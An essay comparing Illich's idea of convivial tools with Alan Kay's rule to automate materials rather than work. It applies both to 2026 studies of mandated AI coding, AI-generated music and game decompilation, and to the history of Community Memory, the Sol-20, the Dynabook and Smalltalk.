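Some employers now require their staff to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the online-shopping company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. A programmer who dislikes one employer's rule can look for another job, but the rule would become a radical monopoly if so many employers adopted it that people who wanted to write code by hand could not find work. More than 70 per cent of developers in a 2026 survey reported using AI every day, but that figure does not show how many had a choice.

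The researchers studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

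The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself had little direct effect. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised users' output by about 50 per cent by the end. The rest of the increase reached all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it also came from AI. The size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

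Reviewers bore much of the burden. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written human comment in the review fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

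This resembles Illich's point about fast and slow travellers, because some developers' speed added to other people's work. It was also hard to opt out of AI. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 never used either of the company's two main AI coding tools, although some may have left before the tools arrived. But by the end the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI, so code reviewers were probably reading a lot of AI output. Most pull requests also went through an automated review, whether or not their authors had used AI that month.

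The tools also changed quickly. The company dropped one in February 2026, about a year after its usage records began, and three major new models came out between September 2025 and February 2026. Illich's accountant had a similar problem, retraining for each generation of computers. Frequent retraining is a burden even if programmers keep all their existing skills.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although Illich would have expected quality to suffer. This is evidence against the idea that the company had passed a second watershed, but it is inconclusive because the researchers' measures miss many defects and give little information about how hard the code will be to maintain.

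Evidence from outside the company is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations and reports that human review tends to decline as signs of AI automation increase. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many AI agents at once, the rate was below 30 per cent, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

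Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether faster coding leads to more finished software. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, they compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone, developers made 180 per cent more commits, or saved sets of changes. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

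The researchers attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25. At zero, extra code could not make up for any missing human work, and higher values mean it could do so more easily. An elasticity of 0.25 is low enough that code piles up wherever people cannot keep pace.

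Users did not benefit in proportion either. More new applications appeared on three of the four marketplaces studied, with little change on the fourth, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The new applications may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data exclude companies' internal software and measure quality only indirectly.

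Illich's point about measuring output instead of purpose fits these results well. There is less sign of his second watershed, the point past which a tool makes things worse. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10 per cent and interactive agents by a further 20 per cent, while agents that work alone added little or nothing more. Illich expected gains to shrink like this as a tool approached the second watershed, but releases did not fall, so these tools do not seem to have passed it.

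Nobody designed these studies to test Illich's ideas, and none measures the loss of alternatives across a whole profession. But they show how companies respond when one stage of work becomes faster than the next. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises companies to find out where people spend too much time and "see how AI can resolve that". Illich would have called this escalation. It may still work if automated reviewers are good enough.

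A calculation like the one for the car would have to add up the hours people spend reviewing code, learning new tools and earning the money to pay for them, then compare that total with the software people actually use. The company's records cover a small part of that total. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while the number of pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. The tool's cost per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, not counting anyone's time.

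## The difference between materials and work

Kay stated his rule on the last page of his 1977 article: "Do not automate the work you are engaged in, only the materials." He wrote it for people who can choose what to automate. Programmers have little choice about that when their employer orders them to use AI.

Materials are what a person works with, such as paints, an instrument or an editable model of a picture. Work is the activity the person wants to do. Kay suggested that people who like to draw should keep drawing and program the computer to give them a new set of paints, and that people who like to play music should program a new kind of instrument instead of a player piano. Illich had drawn a similar contrast in 1973 between tools that people work with and tools that "work" for them.

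Just before the rule, Kay lists ways in which people misuse computers. They use them trivially, to imitate paper, paints and filing cabinets, as a crutch, to remember things they could easily remember themselves, or as an excuse, blaming the machine for human failings. He thought it more serious that people tend to trust things they do not fully understand and credit them with higher powers. Many organisations already based decisions on computer models, and some let the models decide, which he called "profoundly disturbing" at a time when the models were so poor. He compared this to the way readers still believe whatever they see in print.

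Kay did not want people to use computers less. Right after stating the rule, he praises the computer's capacity for "splendid nonsense", such as simulated spacecraft that travel faster than light, and thinks it is a sin to make a computer act like a machine. His warning about crutches goes further than the rule. Few people enjoy memorising telephone numbers, so the rule does not protect that activity, yet Kay disapproved of giving up the ability. He evidently cared about what people can do as well as what they enjoy, but he never said which should come first.

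### The argument behind the rule

Kay did not argue for the rule directly, but the rest of the article contains most of an argument for it:

1. People come to a computer with pursuits of their own, and they value some of these partly for the doing.
2. What they gain from such a pursuit, whether pleasure, skill or a new way of seeing things, comes from taking part in it.
3. If the computer carries out the pursuit, they stop taking part and lose that gain, even if the product is good.
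4. A computer can instead change what people work with, and can supply materials that exist nowhere else.
5. New materials leave people taking part, and can widen what they are able to do.

It follows that people who value an activity should use the computer to improve its materials and keep the activity for themselves.

Kay had seen evidence for the first premise at Xerox. Office managers wanted to automate their paperwork, teachers wanted to illustrate their lessons and children wanted to make pictures and games. He supported the second by comparing computing with writing, whose spread had the deepest effect on the people who became literate. They came to see the world differently, though they did not necessarily become better people. The third premise follows from the second if the computer does take over the whole activity.

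The fourth depends on anyone being able to build a general tool on a computer from the same material, and with the same effort, as any other program. In most trades, only specialists with the right workshop can make tools. Smalltalk, the programming system Kay's group wrote, was a material in this sense.

The fifth premise is the weakest, because a new material can take over part of an activity while seeming only to support it. Someone using a drawing program that straightens every line is still drawing, but makes fewer of the decisions.

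The rule is also limited to work "you are engaged in", so an illustrator who hates sending invoices can automate them without breaking it. Kay's visitors wrote programs for household accounts, and he counted these among their imaginative creations. The rule doesn't require anyone to take up drawing, either. In both of Kay's examples, the person who writes the program is also the person whose activity it affects. He was writing for people who would own their computers, and did not discuss employers who automate their employees' work.

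### New textures, old trades

A professional artist who visited Kay's laboratory spent several months building tools like the ones he used on paper. Eventually he realised that he could program the screen, a mosaic of dots that would keep a mark indefinitely or erase it at once, and he created rich textures that are impossible in ink or paint. Kay called the earlier stage an "impoverished simulation" of an existing medium, the trivial use he warned against, but it also helped this artist get started.

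The artist later used a good deal of automation, with his programs making some of the marks he would have made by hand on paper. If his work had been to place every mark himself, this would have broken the rule. He kept his work only if it was deciding how a picture should look, trying things out and judging the results.

In a similar case, Kay's musical software captured the notes somebody played on a keyboard and displayed them as a score. The player could then lengthen, shorten or change notes and have the computer perform the new version. A player piano also performs stored music, but Kay's users had made the piece and could keep changing it.

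Spell-checking is easy to classify for most writers, because spelling is one of their materials and a program that underlines a doubtful word leaves the decision to them. But for a child learning to spell, spelling is the work. Adults who once spelled well and no longer bother may be using the program as a crutch, though few would call that a serious loss.

Typesetting is a harder case. Kay's system showed documents on the screen in several typefaces, much as they would look in print, and users could design their own letters on a grid of black and white squares. Authors gained a new material, but compositors, who set type for a living, lost their trade as newspapers turned to computers. The *New York Times* printed its last edition set in hot metal in July 1978, less than a year after Kay's article came out.

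Photography appears to break the rule, because a camera makes the likeness that a portraitist would otherwise draw, but photographers found work of their own in choosing the viewpoint, the light and the moment. The division between materials and work shifted again from 1888, when Kodak's customers could post their cameras back to the factory to have the pictures developed. Many were delighted, while other photographers regarded the darkroom as half of their art. Automation that ends one activity can make another possible, but this is little comfort to people who valued the old one.

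### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Factory owners faced a similar choice over machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal to shape. Machinists traditionally controlled these tools with cranks and levers, and judged the cut by feel, sound and sight. After the Second World War, engineers wanted machine tools that ran by themselves but could still make many different parts. The main difficulty was getting the instructions onto tape. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) compares two solutions.

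General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing the tape back produced identical parts. Noble, a historian of technology, called this "a multiplier of skill", because the knowledge of how to cut the part still came from the machinist.

Numerical control began with John Parsons, a maker of helicopter rotor blades who sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated the first machine three years later. Programmers start from the engineering drawing, so no machinist has to make the part first. They describe the part mathematically, work out the cutter's path along as many as five axes, and convert the path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

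In Kay's terms, record-playback automated repetition and left the machinist the work of making the original, while numerical control was an attempt to automate that work too. Numerical control won, partly for technical reasons. The air force wanted complex aircraft parts that required machining on four or five axes, which neither manual methods nor record-playback could do. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the templates and fixtures that guide a cut. The military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and the air force paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories.

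Noble argued that managers also wanted control over their workers. Someone who had watched a demonstration of record-playback asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A General Electric engineer who had helped develop both systems told Noble that numerical control shifted control of feeds, speeds and output from the machinist to management.

Noble acknowledged that he stressed this motive because other accounts usually left it out. His later book on the subject, *Forces of Production* (1984), had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to *David Noble*, an essay on the website of the Society for the History of Technology. Noble's interviews are good evidence that some managers prized control, but they cannot show how much this mattered compared with the air force's money.

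Record-playback also had drawbacks for machinists. A machinist who recorded a part kept control over how it was made, but lost the daily work of making it. Once a tape existed, the shop needed machinists' skill only for new parts and for problems. The system's designer at General Electric had in fact set out to replace them. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at the company, saw the recording lathe and used it in *Player Piano* (1952), in which engineers record a master machinist's movements and then do without him.

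Numerical control removed less work than its promoters expected. Operators still had to correct for worn tools, uneven castings and programming errors. Many firms tried putting unskilled people on the machines, saw their mistake and upgraded the job. Operators also regained some control over the pace of work by turning down the machine's speed, often to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate.

Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why operators did not write their own programs. They said the operators lacked the knowledge. Noble pointed out that operators already set speeds on ordinary machines and often read the tapes, and one manager then admitted that they did not want operators to write the programs.

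By the late 1970s, newer machines had small computers attached, which made it practical to edit a program on the shop floor. General Electric often locked the controls at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, so only supervisors and programmers could make changes. A state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, made similar parts on the same type of machine. Operators there routinely reordered, added and removed steps, and saved the corrected version once a programmer had approved it.

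A Kongsberg programmer did not mind the changes, because he thought the person making the part knew best. All the operators had learned programming, and their union was strong enough to bargain over new technology. Noble noted that the arrangement was unusual even for Norway. The program was one of the operator's materials at Kongsberg, rather than an instruction to the operator as it was at Lynn.

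### Whose work, and under what description

These cases suggest the objection that what one person uses as material is often another person's work. A fibre artist interviewed for *Convivial Fabrication* explained that clothing designers usually draw a garment, or drape cloth on a dummy, and leave a pattern maker to work out the flat pieces. A program that generated the pieces would be a better material for the designer but would take over the pattern maker's work, so Kay's rule seems both to allow and to forbid it.

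The contradiction disappears if the rule is read as advice to a particular "you". The designer is not engaged in making patterns, just as a carpenter is not engaged in sawing logs into planks. But this reading does not protect the pattern maker. Judging whether a designer may fairly adopt the program requires a principle about what people owe each other, such as Illich's view that each person's liberty is limited by the equal liberty of others, and Kay's rule does not provide one.

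The line between materials and work also depends on how broadly one describes the task. Suppose a magazine editor asks an image generator for a picture of a harbour and picks the best of twenty results. The editor has automated the work if the task is drawing, but only the materials if the task is illustrating an article. With a broad enough description, almost anything could count as materials.

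People cannot choose these descriptions freely, because some misrepresent what they set out to do. Someone who wanted to learn to draw and didn't learn has not met that goal, whatever they call the activity afterwards. It helps to ask which decisions the person still makes, and which of those they would mind losing. Some crochet kits come with the "magic ring", the awkward loop that starts the piece, already made. This doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants a stuffed toy, but one who wants to learn crochet misses one of the harder lessons.

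Asking about decisions also reveals changes that a description misses. A sculptor who teaches art recalled that when Adobe Photoshop gained a feature for bevelling edges, his students suddenly bevelled everything, whoever the client was. They would have said they were designing both before and after the feature arrived, but the software had begun to guide their choices.

The distinction remains somewhat vague. People may not know which part of an activity they valued until they have given it up, and even experienced makers disagree about this. One weaver in the study teaches students to keep a walking rhythm at the loom, which someone who only needed cloth would consider a waste of time.

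### When the material pushes back

A deeper objection also comes from the craft study, which drew on interviews with 23 woodworkers, fibre artists and metalworkers conducted between July 2024 and April 2025. A woodworker described listening to a table saw. When the wood goes through the wrong way, the pitch changes and the edge chips, so he turns the piece round and it cuts cleanly. A jewellery designer said she starts with 50 to 70 per cent of an image in her head and usually finds the rest by playing with the metal.

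Some blamed computers for interrupting this exchange. One artist said that the computer "separates you from the material". The woodworker's students, who designed chairs on screen, often wanted seats 20 inches high, which would leave the sitter's legs dangling.

If a craft consists partly of responding to the material, then automating the material takes away some of the work. A simulated plank with no knots would be a new material in Kay's sense, but it would also leave the woodworker with less to do. This objection is stronger than the other two because, if it is right, materials and work are not separate.

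Kay asked for new materials, not effortless ones. The artist at Xerox needed months to discover what the screen could do, and a new instrument takes practice. The woodworker heard his wood through an electric saw, so a powerful tool doesn't have to hide the material from its user. The user still needs to be able to notice how the material responds and act on it.

The researchers do not want craftspeople to abandon computers. Many of the people they interviewed use laser cutters, 3D printers or computer-controlled machines. They propose software that records the knots and cracks in a particular piece of wood, accepts a half-formed idea in place of a finished model, and pauses so that the maker can react. They also cite an experimental system that reverses the usual roles, with a computer generating the path and a person following it by hand, using materials such as flowers and charcoal.

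The researchers disagree with Illich on one point. They think his language of people mastering their tools misses the collaboration with wood or yarn that many of these craftspeople described.

The interviews cannot show how common such complaints are, because the researchers found participants through personal networks, mostly in the north-eastern United States, and began with a question about tensions between materials and computing. But the objection requires only that some crafts work this way, and the evidence for that is good. To meet the objection, Kay's rule should be qualified to say that a new material should still give its user something to respond to.

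### Songs that few people hear

AI song generators go well beyond the player piano, because nobody has to compose the music first. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a press release from the streaming service Deezer, reports that the company receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These make up more than half of all new tracks on peak days but only 1 to 3 per cent of listening, and up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer has a commercial interest in the problem because it licenses its detection software to other companies, but the small share of listening makes AI music look less important to audiences than it would from the upload figures alone.

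Deezer concluded that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud. If so, most of the uploaders were never engaged in making music, and Kay's rule does not apply to them. It also does not apply to someone who generates a birthday song for a sister, since that person is probably engaged in giving a present. It applies to songwriters who enjoy writing songs and start generating them.

In a 2025 blind test for Deezer, 97 per cent of people could not tell two AI-generated songs from a human one. By Kay's reasoning, songwriters who have AI generate their songs would lose something even if nobody could hear the difference.

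Listeners make a distinction roughly like Kay's. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) covered 9,000 people in eight countries. Of these, 54 per cent found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track using AI with little human involvement, while 45 per cent accepted that artist using AI to produce, mix or master tracks. Support for AI as an assistant is lukewarm, and mixing is itself some people's profession. The survey also measures what audiences want from artists, whereas Kay was concerned with what artists get out of playing.

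The technology can also harm musicians who don't use it. An industry study in which Deezer took part estimated that nearly a quarter of creators' income would be at risk by 2028. Deezer withholds royalties from streams it identifies as fraudulent and keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations. In October 2026 it promised to add a switch before the end of the year that removes AI-generated tracks from a user's search results. These measures help human musicians reach listeners, a problem Kay's rule was not meant to solve.

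### The end of decomp.dev

Some video-game enthusiasts spend years reconstructing the source code of old games, the text that programmers originally wrote, from the finished program. In matching decompilation, as gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* explains, the new code must produce the same machine code as the original, byte for byte. A December 2025 post on Simon Willison's weblog adds that the code should look like something a developer of the period could have written. It also describes a hobbyist whose reconstruction of *Snowboard Kids 2* had sped up greatly with a coding agent.

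The website decomp.dev tracked the progress of many such projects. On 15 October 2026 its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that it was closing. Encounter, quoted in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), explained that watching the percentage rise had been a fun way to stay motivated when every fraction took real effort, but people who just wanted to raise it with AI had turned it into "a hollow numbers game". It had also become impossible to keep track of which projects people were leading and which they had left to AI.

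Encounter accepted that AI, with guidance and review, could speed up the work considerably. But Encounter objected to people who copied unfinished projects and completed them with AI, contributing little or nothing to the originals. Others rushed out barely working PC versions of games that volunteers were still decompiling.

VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes Encounter on why the decompilation hobby existed: "We love these games and want to understand how they work". People could now produce a playable version without understanding the code.

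Under Kay's distinction, the source code is a material for players who look for glitches and for hobbyists who want to modify a game or run it on a new machine, so they have good reason to automate its reconstruction. For people who want to understand the game or enjoy the challenge, reconstruction is the work. The gambiconf article describes a compromise, an AI assistant in the programmer's editor that automates the boring steps of reconstructing a single function.

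Anyone who followed Kay's rule and kept decompiling by hand would still have lost much of what they enjoyed, because the hobby depended on other people making the same effort. Advice to individuals cannot protect an activity that people do together. Encounter noted that some projects refused AI for legal or ethical reasons, while others used it but did not want careless contributions. These policies could not bind outsiders, because the projects were open source to encourage people to join in, which also let anyone take the code and finish it elsewhere.

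## How the two ideas shaped personal computers

Both ideas influenced early personal computers. Illich's idea did so through Lee Felsenstein, an engineer in Berkeley, California, who in 1974 designed a computer terminal to fit the description of a convivial tool. Kay developed his idea at Xerox, an hour's drive to the south. The two circles knew each other slightly, but their machines had separate origins. Xerox researchers helped Felsenstein's group get its first computer running, and some came to the suppers where he and others discussed why anyone would want a personal computer.

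### Community Memory

Felsenstein was an engineering student at Berkeley in 1964, when the Free Speech Movement won students the right to organise politically on campus. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lee Felsenstein* (2008), he recalls a night when someone wrongly reported that police had surrounded the campus, and another activist told him to make a police radio at once. He couldn't do it. He had been waiting for the organisers to tell him what to build, and now he saw that they didn't know what was possible, so he decided to have useful things ready before anyone asked.

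Felsenstein wanted people to be able to find each other without going through a central office. Volunteers around San Francisco ran "switchboards", telephone services that kept local information on index cards and often lost track of it when a volunteer left. On a programming course in 1970, Felsenstein learned that users of a computer network could open their files to a small group, a larger one or everybody, and realised that a network could do the switchboards' filing. He joined Resource One, a San Francisco group that had obtained a large secondhand computer once used by Douglas Engelbart. The switchboards did not want to rent terminals at $150 a month, so Efrem Lipkin, a programmer in the group, suggested putting one in a public place to see what people would do with it.

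Community Memory opened in August 1973 at the top of the stairs in Leopold's Records, a Berkeley shop that students had set up to bring down record prices. The terminal was a Teletype, a printer with a keyboard. Felsenstein muffled its noise with a foam-lined cardboard box and cut two holes in it for the user's hands. The terminal stayed connected to the computer in San Francisco all day through one free telephone call. The group had expected people to object to a computer in a record shop, but most asked if they could use it. Musicians soon moved their notices from the paper notice board behind the terminal, and other people typed in poems and drawings made of letters.

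The group later put terminals in a Berkeley shop and a San Francisco library. *Open Collective Memory Systems*, an essay from the late 1970s, puts the traffic at no more than 150 users a day. Users made up their own headings for their messages, and nobody edited or approved what they wrote. By Illich's conditions, this was as convivial as the telephone. It was better than a search engine in that the people who wrote the messages also decided how others would find them.

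Illich had imagined something similar in *Deschooling Society*, a computer that would connect people who wanted to study the same thing. But Felsenstein traced Community Memory to the Free Speech Movement and the programming course, and *Tools for Conviviality* cannot have inspired the plan for a network, which was older than the book.

The equipment was less convivial than the service. An attendant had to stand by to unjam the Teletype. The later terminals had screens, cost $1,500 each and came with a maintenance contract. A technician dropped one keyboard, which knocked the lid off a chip and exposed the silicon inside. He said it would be no problem and put the chip back, and Felsenstein concluded that the contract was not worth its price. Users controlled what they wrote but depended on outsiders to keep the machine working, much like Illich's drivers, who could not repair their cars.

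### A terminal for amateurs

Community Memory also needed cheaper equipment. In 1973 Felsenstein designed the Pennywhistle, a modem, which is a device that converts a computer's signals into sounds a telephone line can carry. Modems normally needed delicate adjustment, but Felsenstein made his adjust itself so that it could also read signals from cassette tape, which runs unevenly. This also meant amateurs could build it from a kit. He recalled that when it went on sale a few years later, the price of a modem fell from $350 to $100.

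In September 1973 the magazine *Radio-Electronics* published Don Lancaster's "TV Typewriter", a device that put typed characters on a television screen. The magazine offered the plans for $2 and expected about 20 orders, but received 10,000. Felsenstein saw that many amateurs wanted to work with digital electronics. But the device was useless as a computer terminal, because the page the user was still reading disappeared when the screen filled up.

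Felsenstein's *The Tom Swift Terminal* (1974) described a better computer terminal, named after the boy inventor in a series of children's books. The manual, subtitled *A Convivial Cybernetic Device*, explained Illich's idea of convivial design at length. Felsenstein argued that the more complex a device is, the less useful it is to society, so designers should keep devices as simple and open-ended as possible.

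The design applied this argument. Felsenstein left out the microprocessor because it was still expensive. The terminal had three main parts, each on its own circuit board. One took in characters from the keyboard or the telephone line, another stored up to 1,024 of them, enough for a screenful, and the third displayed them. All three plugged into a shared set of connections called a bus. Owners could later turn the terminal into a complete computer by adding boards, including a microprocessor once prices fell. Separate boards also make repairs easier, because an amateur can look for a fault by swapping one board at a time.

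Felsenstein wanted to attract people who liked to tinker. His *Report on the Status of the Tom Swift Terminal Design* (1976) gives his objective as encouraging amateurs to take up computer hardware when they would otherwise have had no incentive, in order to solve Community Memory's reliability problems. He later said that to survive in a public place, a computer must grow a computer club around itself. Club members are nearby, understand the machine and can teach others, whereas a maintenance contract brings in a stranger who may not care about it. In *Community Memory Evolves*, an extract from his memoir, he adds that he was relying on the human impulse to play.

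This is stricter than Illich's view, which allowed for something as complex as the telephone network. Felsenstein put more weight on whether users could understand and repair the equipment. That emphasis can be compatible with Illich's requirement that anybody can use a tool easily, even though most people will never solder a circuit board. A public terminal needs only a few people who can repair it, as long as they are willing to help everyone else.

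By 1975 nobody had assembled a Tom Swift Terminal. Amateurs could buy Felsenstein's manual, but it was a specification without a finished circuit diagram, so they would have had to complete the design themselves. He was still working on the circuits when a cheap computer came out.

### From the terminal to the Sol

The cheap computer was the Altair 8800, a kit that *Popular Electronics* announced in its January 1975 issue. It had 256 bytes of memory, enough for about four lines of text, and at first there was nothing to plug into it. On 5 March some 30 people met in a garage to look at one of the first Altairs and founded the Homebrew Computer Club. Felsenstein believes the poor equipment helped the club, because owners had to learn far more than they expected and share what they learned.

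Felsenstein chaired the club's meetings from the fourth one on. At an earlier meeting, he had noticed about half the audience leave a lecture to talk to each other in the hallway, so he made time for these conversations in the programme. People first said briefly what they had or wanted, then sought each other out. He took the format from Community Memory, where a notice told readers whom to contact and why. In the online discussion *Lee Felsenstein* (Fisher, Felsenstein and Lebkowsky, 2025), he recalls a mailing list of 3,500 names by 1978 and counts 37 companies, including Apple, that formed through the meetings.

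Homebrew was the kind of club Felsenstein had hoped for, but it grew up around computers that its members owned, so its success is weak evidence for his aphorism about public computers.

Bob Marsh, who shared a workshop with Felsenstein, co-founded Processor Technology in April 1975 to sell boards for the Altair. He offered Felsenstein the chance to develop the Tom Swift Terminal's display as one of them. On the resulting board, the VDM-1, the computer and the screen shared the same memory, so the picture could change as fast as the computer could write to that memory. Felsenstein calculated that this was equivalent to 875,000 bits per second, at a time when ordinary terminals received 300 or 1,200. That speed made action games possible. Felsenstein argues, with some justification, that sharing memory in this way became standard in personal computers.

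Marsh then asked Felsenstein for a complete computer built around the display. *Popular Electronics* had agreed to feature an "intelligent terminal", and Marsh told Felsenstein not to call it a computer because he was worried about offending the Altair's maker, a big advertiser. When the magazine's technical editor asked what would stop him from adding a memory board and running programs, Felsenstein answered, "Beats me." The machine went on sale as the Sol-20. Felsenstein estimated that Processor Technology made about 12,000 of them and 10,000 display boards before it closed in 1979.

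The Tom Swift Terminal had been meant to grow from a terminal into a computer, and the Sol carried out that plan as a factory-made product. It kept the bus, so owners could still add other companies' boards. Felsenstein spent part of his royalties on equipment for Community Memory, which opened a second version in the 1980s with terminals in three Berkeley food co-operatives and a cultural centre. Some users now filed their messages under as many headings as they could, so almost everybody had to see them, which Felsenstein regards as an early form of spam. Most of these messages were teenage boasting and insults, although he thinks some boys learned to write that way. Letting users choose their own headings had made it easier for one person to get in everyone else's way, which is the danger that Illich's condition about equal use addresses.

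### The Dynabook on paper

Kay's 1972 paper on the Dynabook describes a computer that nobody could yet build. It opens with two nine-year-olds, Beth and Jimmy, fighting a space battle on linked Dynabooks in a park. Beth finds the game too easy, so they decide to add the sun's gravity. She changes the program, but her ship falls in the wrong direction. Because she wants a better game, she learns about coordinates. With a hint from their teacher and a search of the school library's files, she finds that if she puts the sun at zero on both the horizontal and vertical scales, she only has to subtract a little from the ship's speed in each direction, depending on its position.

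Kay thought the Dynabook should weigh less than four pounds, display at least 4,000 characters as clearly as a printed page, and store about 500 pages of a book. He hoped it could sell for $500. He counted 21 chips at $14 each, or $294 for the electronics, and admitted that the estimate was rough. American schools spent $90 to $95 per pupil on books each year, so if a Dynabook replaced textbooks for 40 months, they would save about $300 towards its cost. He predicted that one of the first programs its owners wrote would filter out advertising.

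In May 1972 a Xerox executive refused to fund a small prototype for Kay. That autumn Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker, colleagues at the research centre, offered to build him a machine while the executive was away, using money Kay already had. Thacker had bet he could do it in three months. He started in November and had a machine running the following April. Xerox called it the Alto, and Kay's group called it the Interim Dynabook. Xerox eventually built about 2,000.

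Smalltalk also began with a bet. Kay boasted that he could define the most powerful programming language in the world on a single page, and two colleagues told him to prove it. He worked on it from four to eight every morning for two weeks, and within days Dan Ingalls, one of the two colleagues, had a version running.

### A box named joe

Most programming languages of the time kept data separate from the procedures that changed it. Any procedure that could find a piece of data could alter it, so large programs were very hard to get right. In Smalltalk, everything is an object that has its own memory and acts when it receives a message. Kay explains in his memoir that even 3 + 4 works this way, with the object 3 receiving the message "+ 4" and returning 7. Text handles the plus sign differently, so "kitty" + "kat" gives "kittykat".

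Adele Goldberg, an education specialist in the group, found a way to teach this to beginners. Kay (1998), in *Joe the Box Squeaks*, a message to a Smalltalk mailing list, called it "a brilliant solution to how to start programming". The lesson starts with boxes, a family of objects that the system already contains. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

| The learner types | What happens |
|---|---|
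| box new named "joe" | A square appears |
| joe turn 30 | It turns 30 degrees |
| joe grow -15 | It shrinks by 15 units |
| box new named "jill" | A second square appears |
| jill turn -10 | Jill turns and joe stays still |
| 1 to 10 do (joe turn 20) | Joe spins |
| forever do (joe turn 11. jill turn -13) | Both spin, in opposite directions |

Joe and jill follow the same instructions, but each has its own position, angle and size, so a message to one doesn't change the other. By the last line, the learner has made a small animation.

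Next, the learner opens the definition of the family and sees what "grow" means. The box erases itself, adds the number in the message to its size, and draws itself again. If joe's sides are 100 dots long, "grow -15" changes them to 85. To draw the square, a "brush" moves to joe's position, then draws a side and turns 90 degrees, four times in all. The learner can give every box a new ability by adding it to the definition. *Teaching Smalltalk* (Goldberg and Kay, 1977) describes a course built on such model definitions, which students use, modify and extend.

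### What the children and adults managed

Kay's group wanted the system to suit many kinds of people. *Personal Computing* (1975) lists children from the age of five or six, secretaries, librarians, architects, musicians, housewives and doctors. The 250 children who tried Smalltalk were a much narrower group. According to Maxwell, most of the teaching took place in special classes of 12- and 13-year-olds from a local school's gifted programme, and the group also held Saturday classes for employees' children.

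Marion Goldeen, aged 12, wrote a painting program, and Susan Hamet, also 12, wrote one for drawing illustrations. A 15-year-old made a helicopter simulation in which the user flew over real landscapes taken from satellite maps. Several of these programs were tools that other people could use. The researchers were surprised that the children found the abstract idea of objects and messages as easy to learn as more concrete ways of programming.

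In his 1977 article, Kay reported that some six- and seven-year-olds could name a complicated set of instructions and then use the name, but they had trouble foreseeing what their programs would do. Children of eight to ten planned better and could use a quality such as size to stand for different numbers at different times. By 11 or 12 they were much better at planning general tools. Adults went through the same stages faster and usually made their own tools after a few weeks' practice. Kay did not know whether the limits depended on age itself or on experience, but suspected that working with computers might help children progress sooner.

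The hardest problem was design. Kay compared it to bridging a gap with bricks, which is easy for someone who knows about the arch and nearly impossible for anyone else. He found out how serious the problem was when he taught adults at the research centre who were not programmers. He asked them to make a simple card file for names and addresses, which he had thought was well within their reach, but they could not come close. Afterwards he counted 17 ideas in the program that were not obvious.

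Kay later admitted that the successes were "real, but they weren't as general as we thought". He wrote that the children did not come from average backgrounds and that the researchers had paid more attention to what went well than to the difficulties. The trials are good evidence that some children can build useful software if they have a suitable language and skilled teachers. They cannot show how many people could learn to do it, because the children were a selected group and the trials made no comparison with other methods.

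The trials also showed a drawback of giving users complete freedom. The early version of Smalltalk let each user change the language's grammar. Goldberg and her colleague Joan Ross found that pupils and teachers then had trouble reading each other's programs, and so could not easily discuss them. The next major version had a more consistent grammar.

### What the industry kept

In early 1976 Kay worried that the project was drifting away from children, and he proposed scrapping Smalltalk and starting again. His colleagues preferred to improve it, and Ingalls built a fast new version that professional programmers loved. Kay left on sabbatical in 1979 and did not return. Goldberg, who had led much of the work with children, then prepared a version for use outside Xerox. Banks, shipping firms and insurance companies came to use it, and one supplier boasted that its Smalltalk sorted the French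 fries at McDonald's. Smalltalk's approach to programming spread much further through later languages such as Java.

Apple brought overlapping windows and the mouse to the public. Apple co-founder Steve Jobs visited Xerox with his team in 1979, and in Maxwell's account he adopted the look of Smalltalk but ignored the system for changing it. The Macintosh, released in 1984, had windows, menus and a mouse, but no built-in way for owners to make their own tools.

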